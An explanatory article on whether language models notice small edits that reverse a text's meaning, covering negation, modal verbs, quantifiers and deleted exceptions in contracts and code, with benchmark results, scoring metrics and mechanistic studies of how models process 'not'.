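# Can language models detect small edits that reverse a document's meaning?

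## What is a reversing edit, and what counts as detecting one?

A reversing edit changes a few words or symbols so that what a text states, requires or does becomes incompatible with the original. Such edits are hard for any reader to notice because the subject, vocabulary and tone stay the same. Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Lawyers now use them to check contracts, analysts to go through reports, and programmers to review code. Whether a model detects a reversing edit depends on what it is given and on what counts as detection.

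### One clause, seven edits

Suppose a company buys a machine under this (invented) clause:

> The Supplier is liable for all defects in the machine. The Supplier shall repair a defect within 30 days and pay the Customer $5,000, unless the Customer caused the defect.

The clause has thirty words. Six of the edits below add or replace a single word or figure, and the seventh cuts six words from the end.

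| Kind of edit | Change | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "is liable" becomes "is not liable" | The Supplier gains. The Customer bears the cost of a faulty machine. |
| Modal verb | "shall repair" becomes "may repair" | The Supplier gains. Repair and payment are now its own choice. |
| Quantifier | "all defects" becomes "some defects" | The Supplier gains. It can answer any complaint by saying that this defect is not among the "some". |
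| Exception clause | "unless the Customer caused the defect" disappears | The Customer gains. The Supplier must repair, and pay for, damage that the Customer did. |
| Connective | "and pay" becomes "or pay" | The Supplier gains. It picks whichever remedy is cheaper. |
| Party | "the Customer caused" becomes "the Supplier caused" | The Supplier gains. It escapes in exactly the cases where it is at fault. |
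| Amount | "$5,000" becomes "$500" | The Supplier gains $4,500 on every defect. |

All seven change the clause's legal force, meaning what it obliges, permits or forbids, for whom, and to what extent. Courts decide cases on single words like these. A US statute said that the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" certain contracts to veteran-owned small businesses, and the government argued that this left it some discretion. Howe reported in *Opinion analysis* that the Supreme Court justices unanimously disagreed. Their ruling, *Kingdomware* (2016), contains the rule of thumb that most drafters follow, which is that "shall" usually connotes a requirement and "may" implies discretion, though "usually" leaves room for context.

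Deleting an exception clause (wording such as "unless" or "except where" that removes cases from a rule) is a special case because it leaves no suspicious word behind. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute over a contract that lacked a waiver of consequential damages (knock-on losses such as lost profit). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee. Nobody had tampered with that contract, but a reader can't tell from the page alone whether a missing safeguard was forgotten or removed.

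Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, similarly sorted edits to Quebec statutes by legal effect rather than grammar. The six main families change duty or discretion, the party, negation, an amount (by a factor of ten), "all" or "some", and "before" or "after". An edit of the last kind would turn "within 30 days" in our clause into "after 30 days". Baral put swaps of "and" and "or" in a separate tier, which makes sense because the same swap can change the meaning a lot or hardly at all. "Repair and pay" requires two remedies and "repair or pay" only one, but a duty to keep records of "sales and returns" hardly differs from a duty to keep records of "sales or returns". Baral's 373 altered sentences had an average word overlap of 0.93 with the originals, where 1 means the same set of words.

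Reports are open to the same treatment: a share price "rose" or "fell", and growth of 8% becomes 28%. So is code. Here are two lines that protect a machine from overheating:

```
if temperature > 90:
    shut_down()
```

If a program stops a machine when its temperature reading is `> 90`, changing `>` to `<` makes the machine stop when cool and keep running when hot, which could start a fire. Changing `>` to `>=` only makes the machine also stop at exactly 90. Both are semantics-altering changes, a term for any change that makes a program behave differently for at least one input, but only the first reverses the rule.

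### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a model "caught" an edit, they may mean that it detected a change in the text, detected a change in meaning, identified which edit changed the meaning, or assessed whether the change matters. A reviewer can have one of these abilities without having the next.

If the original is available, an ordinary comparison program can detect changed text without artificial intelligence. The standard manual, the Free Software Foundation's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), describes two such programs: `diff`, which lists the lines that differ between two files, and `cmp`, which compares files byte by byte. Given two complete text files and the default settings, neither program misses a changed character, however long the document is. But `diff` has an option to ignore all white space, which makes it treat "now here" and "nowhere"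 as the same text.

`diff` cannot tell a change of meaning from a change of wording. Horwitz (1990), in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, showed this with a tiny program that sets x to 0, sets it to 1 if some condition holds, copies x into y and prints y. If x is renamed to a throughout, a text comparison flags every line that contains the name, although the program prints exactly what it printed before. If instead the 1 in the original program is changed to a 2, the comparison flags only that line, although the lines that copy and print the value also behave differently. Similarly, a new definition of "business day" on page 2 of a contract moves every deadline on page 40.

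Determining exactly which parts of a program have changed in meaning is an undecidable problem, which means that no algorithm can do it for every possible program. Horwitz's method therefore may list some parts whose behaviour is unchanged, to avoid missing any whose behaviour has changed. A reviewer can still be right about most real edits, but no tool can always identify changes in meaning as exactly as `diff` identifies changes in wording.

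Recognizing that a document's meaning changed is easier than identifying the edit that changed it, but a reviewer who can do only the first is not much help with a forty-page contract. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 418 short Python programs, applying between one and five automatic changes to each. At most one change altered what the program did, for instance by flipping a comparison operator or swapping "and" with "or"; the rest were harmless, such as renaming a variable. Five models had to judge whether the two versions were equivalent and, if not, which kind of change was responsible. Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized open model, judged equivalence correctly for 94.7% of pairs but identified the responsible change in only 54.4%. It identified the harmful change 94% of the time when that was the only change, and 41% of the time when there were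 also three harmless ones.

Whether a change matters depends partly on information outside the text. The law supplies a test for some documents, such as cheques and promissory notes. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 3-407* defines an alteration as an unauthorised change that purports to modify a party's obligation "in any respect", and a fraudulent alteration generally releases the party whose obligation it affects. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 3-407* as it stood in March 2025, calls a change material if it alters any party's contract, and expressly includes removing part of the signed writing. Under these rules even a change from $5,000 to $5,001 counts, though a lawyer with little time before signing would be right to focus on other changes. To rank edits by importance, a reviewer has to know something about the deal, such as how often the machines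 involved break and who usually breaks them.

### With the original, and without it

In comparison review, the model receives both the original and the altered version, while in single-version review it receives only one. Some edits are harder to detect without the original. In the table of edits, "The Supplier is not liable" contradicts the sentence after it, so a careful reader could query it without seeing the original. But "may repair" contradicts nothing, and many honest contracts say "may", so a reader with only the altered page can't know that this one used to say "shall". That reader can only look for inconsistencies within the document, conflicts with the law, and departures from what is normal in the trade.

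Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, tested both settings with the same planted edits, which are changes researchers insert on purpose so that they know the right answer. They altered 1,826 paragraphs of financial news. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given one paragraph and had to classify it as true or manipulated, it was right 45.7% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. When it was given the original beside the altered paragraph, its accuracy was 96.8%. Not all of that gap can be credited to the original, because the question changed too. In the comparison, the model was told that there had been a manipulation and only had to choose which of four types it was.

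Showing a model the second text does not always help, and in tests on code it has lowered scores. *SV-TrustEval-C* (2025), which pairs safe code with unsafe code, reports one score of 24.3% when each question came separately and 15.3% when both halves of a pair shared a prompt. A score from one setting therefore does not show whether the score in the other would be higher or lower, or by how much.

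The published name of a result may not show which setting it comes from. PrimeVul is a well-known collection of program functions (named blocks of code) with security flaws, each paired with its repaired version. Some researchers show a model one function at a time. *TREAT* (2025) describes a test on PrimeVul pairs in which the model sees both versions at once and returns two labels, but it reports the results under the same headings. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used both settings in one benchmark. Their models had the original contract when asked whether a discrepancy existed, but only the altered contract when asked what type it was.

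### How a language model reads a page

A model receives text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list, each represented by a number. A common English word such as "not" or "may" is usually one token, while a rare word splits into several. So when "shall" becomes "may", the model receives a different number at that position. If it still misses the edit, the problem is in how it processes the token after receiving it.

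A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. Words with opposite meanings often have similar uses ("prices rose", "prices fell"), so their embeddings can be close together. Engineers also compute a single embedding for a whole sentence or document and compare two texts by measuring how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. This score depends heavily on topic and shared vocabulary, which a reversing edit barely changes.

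Attention is the mechanism that lets tokens affect one another. At each position, the model calculates weights for the other positions it can draw on (in most chat models, the earlier ones) and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. A "not" changes how the model handles the rest of a sentence only to the extent that later positions draw on it, and it shares the available weight with all the other text they can draw on. In comparison review, but not in single-version review, attention can also link a word in the altered version to its counterpart in the original.

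Many current models reason before answering by writing out intermediate steps. Every token they write becomes input for the next, so a model can list the differences, work out what each one does, and only then give a verdict. Saghatchian and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on small code changes by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, its accuracy rose from 88.0% to 99.6% on whether two programs were equivalent, and from 43.5% to 93.5% on which change was to blame. Scores from models that had to answer immediately should not be used to judge how well the same models do when they can reason first.

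### Keeping score

Suppose ten of 1,000 contracts contain a reversing edit, and a reviewer flags nine of those ten along with 99 of the 990 unaltered contracts. The hit rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of altered texts that are flagged, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered texts that are flagged, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are altered, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%. Someone who acts on these flags will open twelve contracts for each edit found, even though the hit rate and false-alarm rate both look good.

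Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 90% in this example. A reviewer who cleared all 1,000 contracts unread would reach 99%. To avoid that absurdity many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low for a reviewer who clears everything but far too high for one who flags everything, as *AEGIS* (2026) points out for a test set with 435 flawed functions and 435 repaired ones. A reviewer who calls every function flawed has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, with a false-alarm rate of 100%.

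Scoring by pairs deals with both. Each pair consists of a faulty text and its sound twin, and the reviewer gives a verdict on each. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced PrimeVul, set out the four things that can happen. The pair is correct if the reviewer flags the faulty version and clears the sound one. It is both flagged or both cleared if the two verdicts agree, and reversed if the reviewer clears the faulty version and flags the sound one. The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs in the correct group. The net score is that rate minus the share of reversed pairs. (*AEGIS* uses the same quantity and calls it VP-S.)

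Subtracting reversed pairs ensures that a reviewer with no ability scores zero. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) uses such a reviewer as its baseline, one that flags any text with a fixed probability p, regardless of content. It flags the faulty version and clears the sound one with probability p(1 − p), and does the reverse with the same probability, so the net score is zero for every p. It flags both versions with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². Because half of all the texts are faulty, half of those it flags are too, which gives it a precision of 0.5. Its recall is p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + 2p).

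| Probability of flagging (p) | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 21% | 21% | 49% | 9% | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.67 |

At p = 0.7, this reviewer gets a fifth of all pairs right and an F1 of 0.58 without reading the documents. Its F1 rises the more it flags. Real models show the same pattern. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 on code correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both halves of a pair (rank correlation 0.86) but barely with how many pairs it got right (0.16).

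The net score equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, because a pair with both versions flagged adds one to each count and cancels out of the difference. This means the score can be calculated even when a paper does not report results for pairs. A score of zero can come from random guessing, or from a reviewer who attends only to what the two versions share and so always gives both the same verdict.

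The pair-correct rate is harder to interpret because the score expected from guessing depends on how the versions are shown. A reviewer who sees one version at a time and flags documents at a fixed rate, regardless of content, can expect to get at most 25% of pairs correct. If the reviewer sees both versions side by side and knows that exactly one is faulty, guessing yields 50%. A pair-correct rate of 40% would therefore be evidence of real ability when the versions are shown separately, but worse than chance when they are shown together.

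Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on commercial contracts into which they had inserted various flaws. For one type, ambiguous wording at odds with the law, the model's recall was 91.8%, its precision 48.7%, its F1 63.7% and its accuracy 48.1%. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 95%, so recall was high because the model flagged nearly every contract, and it flagged sound contracts slightly more often than altered ones. Flagging 92% of the contracts at random would have given an F1 of 65%.

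## Do models act on a "not", or answer as if it were absent?

Adding or removing a "not" is the simplest edit that reverses meaning. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the word changes a model's internal calculations, but often by too little to change its answer. How often this happens depends greatly on the task.

Early models handled negation badly. In 2020 Kassner and Schütze argued that pre-training, in which a model learns only by predicting text, did not teach negation well enough, according to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 Truong and colleagues ran models of the GPT-3 generation on six negation tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reports that the models were insensitive to negation, that larger ones did no better or even worse, and that only instruction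 tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, eased the problem. García-Ferrero and colleagues, also in 2023, confirmed the weakness on about 400,000 sentences and found that extra training reduced it but did not eliminate it.

### The same question with and without "not"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer models still have this weakness. It takes questions from six existing tests and adds up to four negated versions of each question, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of India?" becomes "What is not the capital of India?" Two of the tests cover real-world facts, two require reasoning about people and relations, often invented ones, and two use questions about pictures.

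Their rules produced 126,756 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then checked that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous, and that the negation reversed the whole question and nothing else. This left 105,048 pairs, about half of them for the final test. Most of the rejected pairs contained "never", which adds a reference to time as well as negating the question. For example, a city that is not the capital today may once have been the capital.

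Each model answered the original and negated questions separately. The main measure, the answer-change rate, is the share of correctly answered original questions for which the model gave an answer with a different meaning to the negated version. If a model correctly names 100 capitals and then repeats 52 of them when asked what is *not* the capital, its answer-change rate is 48%. A second measure checks whether the new answer is the right kind of thing, such as a city.

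| Model | Facts (PopQA) | Invented families (PhantomWiki) | Invented worlds (SynthWorlds) | Pictures (GQA) | Average over all tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.8% | 66.4% | 35.0% | 46.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 50.4% | 42.3% | 58.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 70.1% | 42.9% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.4% | 63.3% | 24.5% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 26.8% | 32.2% | text only | 28.9% |
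| OLMo 3 7B | 56.2% | 65.3% | 30.5% | text only | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3% | 39.1% | 31.6% | 61.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3% | 67.0% | 34.9% | 73.7% | 60.3% |

On average, the models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of the cases they had first answered correctly. When they did change it, the new answer was of the right kind 87% to 98% of the time. In a reversal of the 2023 pattern, larger models now do better, at least within Google's Gemma 3 family. The average score there rises from 39.1% for the smallest model tested to 62.6% for the largest.

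The SynthWorlds column matters for document review. Its answers include made-up names such as "Thalric Kytarathian Stormrider", which no model can have learned as a fact about the real world, and yet no model changed its answer in more than 43% of cases. So a model does not need years of exposure to an answer in order to get stuck on it. (SynthWorlds is the smallest of the six sets, with 840 pairs, so its figures are the least precise.)

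Models repeated their original answer under negation more often when they had assigned it a higher probability, although being certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain might be expected to make it easier to avoid "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital. Repetition was also associated with a tendency to give stock answers. A model that tends to answer "Paris" whenever a question asks what is not a capital will do well on Spain and badly on France. Yoon and colleagues found that, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and test, the answer-change rate was lower when the stock answer was also the original answer than when it was not.

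### How the word travels through the model

To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined four open models, chiefly Gemma 3 12B. They ran the original and the negated question, copied one piece of the internal calculation from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. A large movement means that the copied piece matters. For a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", the results suggest this sequence:

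1. In the early layers (a layer is one round of attention and further calculation), attention carries a signal from "not" to neighbouring words that say what kind of answer the question wants, here "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, those words and others pass the signal on to the last token of the question, where the model forms its answer. Almost nothing travels there directly. Swapping the direct path moved the preference 1.3% of the way back, while swapping the path from "the capital of" moved it 21.9%.
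3. At the last token, the signal looks much the same whatever the question was. Subtracting the average signal brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.
4. Later layers respond in three ways. Some attention heads, which are units that each calculate their own attention weights, draw less on "Spain", the word that leads to "Madrid". Others draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons raise the scores of stock candidates such as "Paris".

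The model lowers the score for "Madrid", raises some others and gives the answer with the highest score. No step in this sequence reliably checks whether that answer is still "Madrid" and rejects it if so. A correction of fixed size can therefore fail when the model is confident in the original answer. To use invented numbers, suppose "not" lowers Madrid's score by 2 points and raises Paris's by 1. Paris wins if Madrid started 1 point ahead, but if Madrid started 4 points ahead, it stays ahead by 1 and the model repeats it.

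Measurements inside the model are consistent with this. One important head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when Gemma 3 12B succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the correction in 606 failures, and the model stopped repeating itself in 42% of them.

This explanation is still incomplete. If models keep confident answers despite a "not" because these heads retrieve them more strongly, retrieval before the "not" arrives should be stronger when models fail. Yoon and colleagues found no evidence of this in any of the four models. The average signal in step 3 also had far more influence in the two Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen.

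Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the errors to attention in the models' later layers. They gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of two endings. The models preferred the right ending in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation but in only 45% to 58% of those with it. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the scores toward the right ending. When the researchers stopped later attention from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69% at the best setting for each model. They conclude that earlier layers process the negation correctly, but late attention outweighs it by promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog".

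One group attributes wrong answers to a weak correction, and the other to a competing shortcut. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a wrong answer does not prove that the model failed to process the "not".

### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The method takes the change that "not" already causes in these scores and multiplies it:

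target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

The method picks the smallest multiplier β, with a minimum of 1, that puts another answer ahead of the original by at least as much as the original first led. In the example above, suppose Madrid starts at 10 and Paris at 6, a lead of 4, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7. Multiplying those changes by a β of about 2.7 gives Madrid 4.7 and Paris 8.7, so Paris leads by 4. If Madrid had started only 1 point ahead, β would stay at 1, because the same changes would already put Paris far enough ahead. The method then trains the model towards the target scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

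Gemma 3 12B was trained this way on about 15,000 pairs of factual questions. Its answer-change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from the same source, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five tests. Its average on four general ability tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

The rival methods show that a model can reach a high answer-change rate while learning very little about "not". Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers reached 96.8%, but on average 92% of the answers within a category were identical. Two methods that directly suppressed the original answer scored above 99%, but at most about half of their new answers were the right kind of thing.

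### Is the question too strange?

People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question has thousands of correct answers and no obvious purpose, so a helpful reader might assume the "not" is a typo and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues did not give the test to people, so we don't know how often people would do this. Besides difficulty with negation, the headline figures may also reflect a reluctance to take an odd request literally.

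Models handle negation much better when they translate. In *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models translate sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models kept the negation almost perfectly, although French splits it in two (*ne ... pas*) and Chinese can fuse it with the verb. Yoon and colleagues also tested four of these models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which repeated 71% of its answers in their test. A model that preserves a "not" in translation can therefore still fail to act on it when asked to name something.

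Nguyen and colleagues also found that the models represent negation in a similar way across languages. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for English sentences with and without "not", then added or subtracted that difference as the model translated. Adding it put a negation into 48% to 100% of the translations, depending on the model and source language, and subtracting it removed the negation in 77% to 99% of them. This is good evidence that the models represent negation and use it, but it doesn't show whether they would work out its consequences in a long document.

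One of those consequences is scope, the part of a sentence that a "not" applies to. "The Supplier shall not charge for repairs and shall pay for transport" gives the Customer free transport. Without the second "shall", the "not" may also cover the payment. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, asked two small models to mark the scope of a negation after ten examples. Qwen3 4B was right 76.0% of the time when it copied out the affected words, 32.6% when it gave only the last of them, and never when it had to label each token 0 or 1. The sentences were the same, so much of the difference must come from the answer format. Even 76.0% is not very good, since a simple rule of thumb got 55.7%.

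### Clearer questions, more reasoning, stronger models

The problem persists when the question is more natural. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he should rob the store and, in a separate prompt, that he should not. A model that rejects one proposal ought to accept the other.

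Four small open models agreed with the "should" proposals 24% of the time and with the "should not" proposals 23% of the time, so on average the "not" made almost no difference. Elkins and Chun report the second figure as 77% endorsement of the action, because they count disagreement with "should not" as support for it, but they call this an upper bound. Two people read a sample of 198 answers and found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not endorsements. Often the model's explanation opposed the action that its one-word verdict supported. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) uses the same framings and reports that open models disagreed with "They should NOT rob the store" 80% of the time. Without a similar check by human readers, that figure does not show that the models favour robbery.

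Apparent support changed less among the larger commercial models. By the same count, it rose from 25% to 34% among the American models when the proposal became negative, and fell from 37% to 21% among the Chinese ones. In all of these cases, the models were giving opinions about somebody else's choice. Elkins and Chun did not test whether a model obeys a prohibition, such as an instruction not to approve a contract with unlimited liability.

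Their study does contain a useful comparison on reasoning. It measured how far each model's apparent support for a proposal swung across four wordings, two of them negative. Support from xAI's Grok 4.1 swung by 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. Step-by-step reasoning produced even larger gains on code, as the previous section described. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found much less benefit on 100 everyday trick questions, where reasoning added about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 even lost 13.3 points on questions about negation and exceptions, but that category has only five questions. Tang reports 300 answers per model, which works out at three per question, so the drop amounts to two answers out of fifteen.

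Nobody has rerun the capital-of-Spain test with reasoning switched on and off. Yoon and colleagues do not say which setting they used for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and neither is its maker's strongest model. I expect reasoning would raise the 48.0% and 60.3% scores considerably, because a model that writes "the capital is Madrid, so I need another city" has written down the answer it needs to avoid.

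Models' accuracy also depends on how a negation is worded. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models simple questions about likelihood, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They negated the questions in several ways, for instance with "incorrect" in place of "not correct". Accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed by up to 64 percentage points. Most of the models also leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" whatever the question, and only nine beat chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no". This makes yes-or-no tests harder to interpret, because a model that says "yes" to every question can appear to be ignoring only the "not".

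### When the familiar version wins

Models can also fall back on an expected answer when the edit is not a negation. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese, mostly classic puzzles, for *Recitation over Reasoning*, and changed a phrase in each so that it needed a different solution. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 solved 86.1% of the originals and 29.9% of the altered problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Both models reason at length before answering, but they did about as well on the altered problems as models that don't.

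The models may have mistaken the changes for typing errors and silently corrected them. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a notice that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal meaning. The notice raised o1's score on altered problems to 41.0%, so silent correction may explain some of the failures, but clearly not most. The notice also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers noticed that models given the notice often became too strict about wording, for example by disputing what "fair" means in a question about a fair game. A model this strict would raise many false alarms when reviewing contracts.

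*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes the same behaviour in o3 and Qwen3 32B on altered competition mathematics and well-known logic puzzles. One of the three patterns it identifies is distrust of the input. Overriding an unlikely condition may be appropriate in a chat, but a review for tampering is meant to find such conditions.

The effect persists in newer models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so Friday can simply be the day he arrived. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The pattern was reversed for 100 adults, who averaged 50.5%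 on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve its altered version.

The models differed widely, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time across both kinds of riddle and usually detected that the trick was gone, while every other model treated more than a third of the altered riddles as if they still contained a trick. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore show how current models answer after a quick reading, and Gemini's score shows that a model can usually answer correctly even under those conditions.

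### From riddles to standard clauses

Contracts are full of wording that models have seen many times. One common clause is "Neither party may assign this agreement without the other's consent." Deleting the "N" and capitalising the "e" gives "Either party may assign this agreement without the other's consent," which is still grammatical but permits what the original forbids. The riddle results suggest that a model that has memorised the usual version could describe the edited clause as forbidding assignment without consent.

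The effect may be smaller for contracts than for the riddles, for two reasons. First, the test by Yoon and colleagues put the "not" in a peculiar question, whereas a contract reviewer usually asks an ordinary question about a document that contains the "not". The translation results suggest that models handle that situation better. Second, contracts vary more than the riddles, each of which has one famous answer. Many honest agreements let a party assign without consent, for example, so models have been trained on both versions. The pull toward the familiar wording should be strongest where practice hardly varies, as with a clause that excuses both sides from performing during a war or flood.

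But those are also the clauses in which a change should be easiest to spot, provided the model compares what it reads with what it expects. The same familiarity that leads a model to read "neither" where the page says "either" could lead it to flag "either" as unusual. The outcome may depend on the request. A model asked to "summarise the assignment clause" may give the usual summary, while one asked to "list every term that departs from normal practice" is being asked for the difference directly. None of the experiments in this section compared those two requests or changed a word in a standard clause, so the size of the effect in contracts is unknown. The figures of 50% and 30% come from riddles and puzzles, so they are a reason to test models on contracts but not an estimate of how often a model would misread one.

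## Do models keep "may", "must", "all" and "unless" apart?

These words determine whether a rule is mandatory, whom it covers and which cases are exempt. Recent models mostly distinguish the words in short, plain sentences. They do worse when a text leaves a question open, and they often change the strength of a claim when they rewrite it.

### Must, may and need not

Suppose a lease has a clause about repainting the walls:

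| The Tenant ... | If the Tenant repaints | If the Tenant does not |
|---|---|---|
| must repaint | allowed | breach |
| may repaint | allowed | allowed, unless another clause requires it |
| need not repaint | allowed, unless another clause forbids it | allowed |
| must not repaint | breach | allowed |
| may not repaint | breach, on the usual reading | allowed |

Adding "not" to "must" creates a ban. To cancel the duty instead, a drafter has to write "need not" or "is not required to". Adding "not" to "may" usually creates a ban too, so "must not" and "may not" mean the same thing even though "must" and "may" don't. Logicians write O for "it is obligatory to" and P for "it is permitted to":

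not P(repaint) = O(not repaint)

not O(repaint) = P(not repaint)

The first line equates "may not" with "must not", and the second equates "need not" with "may leave the walls alone". "May not" is the riskiest of these wordings because it can also mean "may choose not to". Longer phrases are risky too. For example, deleting "be required to" from "The Landlord shall not be required to repair the roof" changes the landlord's freedom not to repair the roof into a ban on repairing it.

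*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 short problems about whether one statement about duties or permissions follows from another. Without worked examples, GPT-4o never inferred "must" from "may" in 60 problems, or "not allowed" from "not required" in another 60. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrongly inferred "not allowed" from "not required" 45% of the time.

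GPT-4o was worse at recognising that two wordings express the same rule. It accepted inferences like "You are not permitted to litter" to "It is mandatory not to litter" 72% of the time, and only 32% when told to think step by step. In a contract review, this weakness would cause false alarms about harmless rewording rather than missed edits. GPT-4o also rejected 43% of the inferences from a duty to a permission, but some of those rejections look right. For example, the test expected "You can choose to take care of your health" to follow from "You must take care of your health". All five models date from 2024, so newer ones should do at least as well on problems this short.

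### One party's duty is the other's right

A contract reviewer also has to know which party a word like "must" or "may" applies to. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset called LEXDEMOD to test this. Crowdworkers labelled about 7,000 sentences from 23 leases, taking one party's point of view at a time. The labels were obligation, entitlement, prohibition, permission, no obligation and no entitlement. For example, "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord.

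The workers also marked the words that created each duty or right. "Shall" made up 44.6% of these, but it appeared under obligations, entitlements and the absence of either, so the word alone does not show which of these a sentence expresses. The best model, RoBERTa-large, got every label right for 76.7% of sentences. This fell to 49.5% when the researchers did not tell it which party to consider. Permissions were the easiest to label because most use "may". Prohibitions were among the hardest, partly because the negation can be some way from the verb, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may".

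More recent work tests whether models can apply rules, not only label them. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, collected 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law. They picked out a hard subset in each area and tested models up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's o3 had the best results on the hard tax calculations (44.4%) and the hard baggage fees (90.8%), both times by translating the rules into a program. These tasks also require arithmetic and working code, so a wrong answer does not show that a model confused a duty with a permission.

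### All, some, no and only

Quantifiers such as "all" and "some" determine how many people or things a rule covers. Here is a rule about who can enter a laboratory:

| Wording | A particular employee | An outsider |
|---|---|---|
| All employees may enter | allowed | not addressed |
| Some employees may enter | not settled | not addressed |
| No employee may enter | forbidden | not addressed |
| Only employees may enter | usually read as allowed, but not strictly settled | forbidden |

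"All employees may enter" and "only employees may enter" are easy to mix up because both link employees with entry, but the first means that being an employee is enough to get in, while the second means that it is necessary. Ozeki and colleagues tested a version of this confusion. "All first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student" do not imply that Mia is exempt, because other students may have to submit assignments too. Concluding that she is exempt treats "all" as if it were "only". The models did particularly badly on this pattern, although they did well at inferring "Mia must submit assignments" from "Mia is a first-year student".

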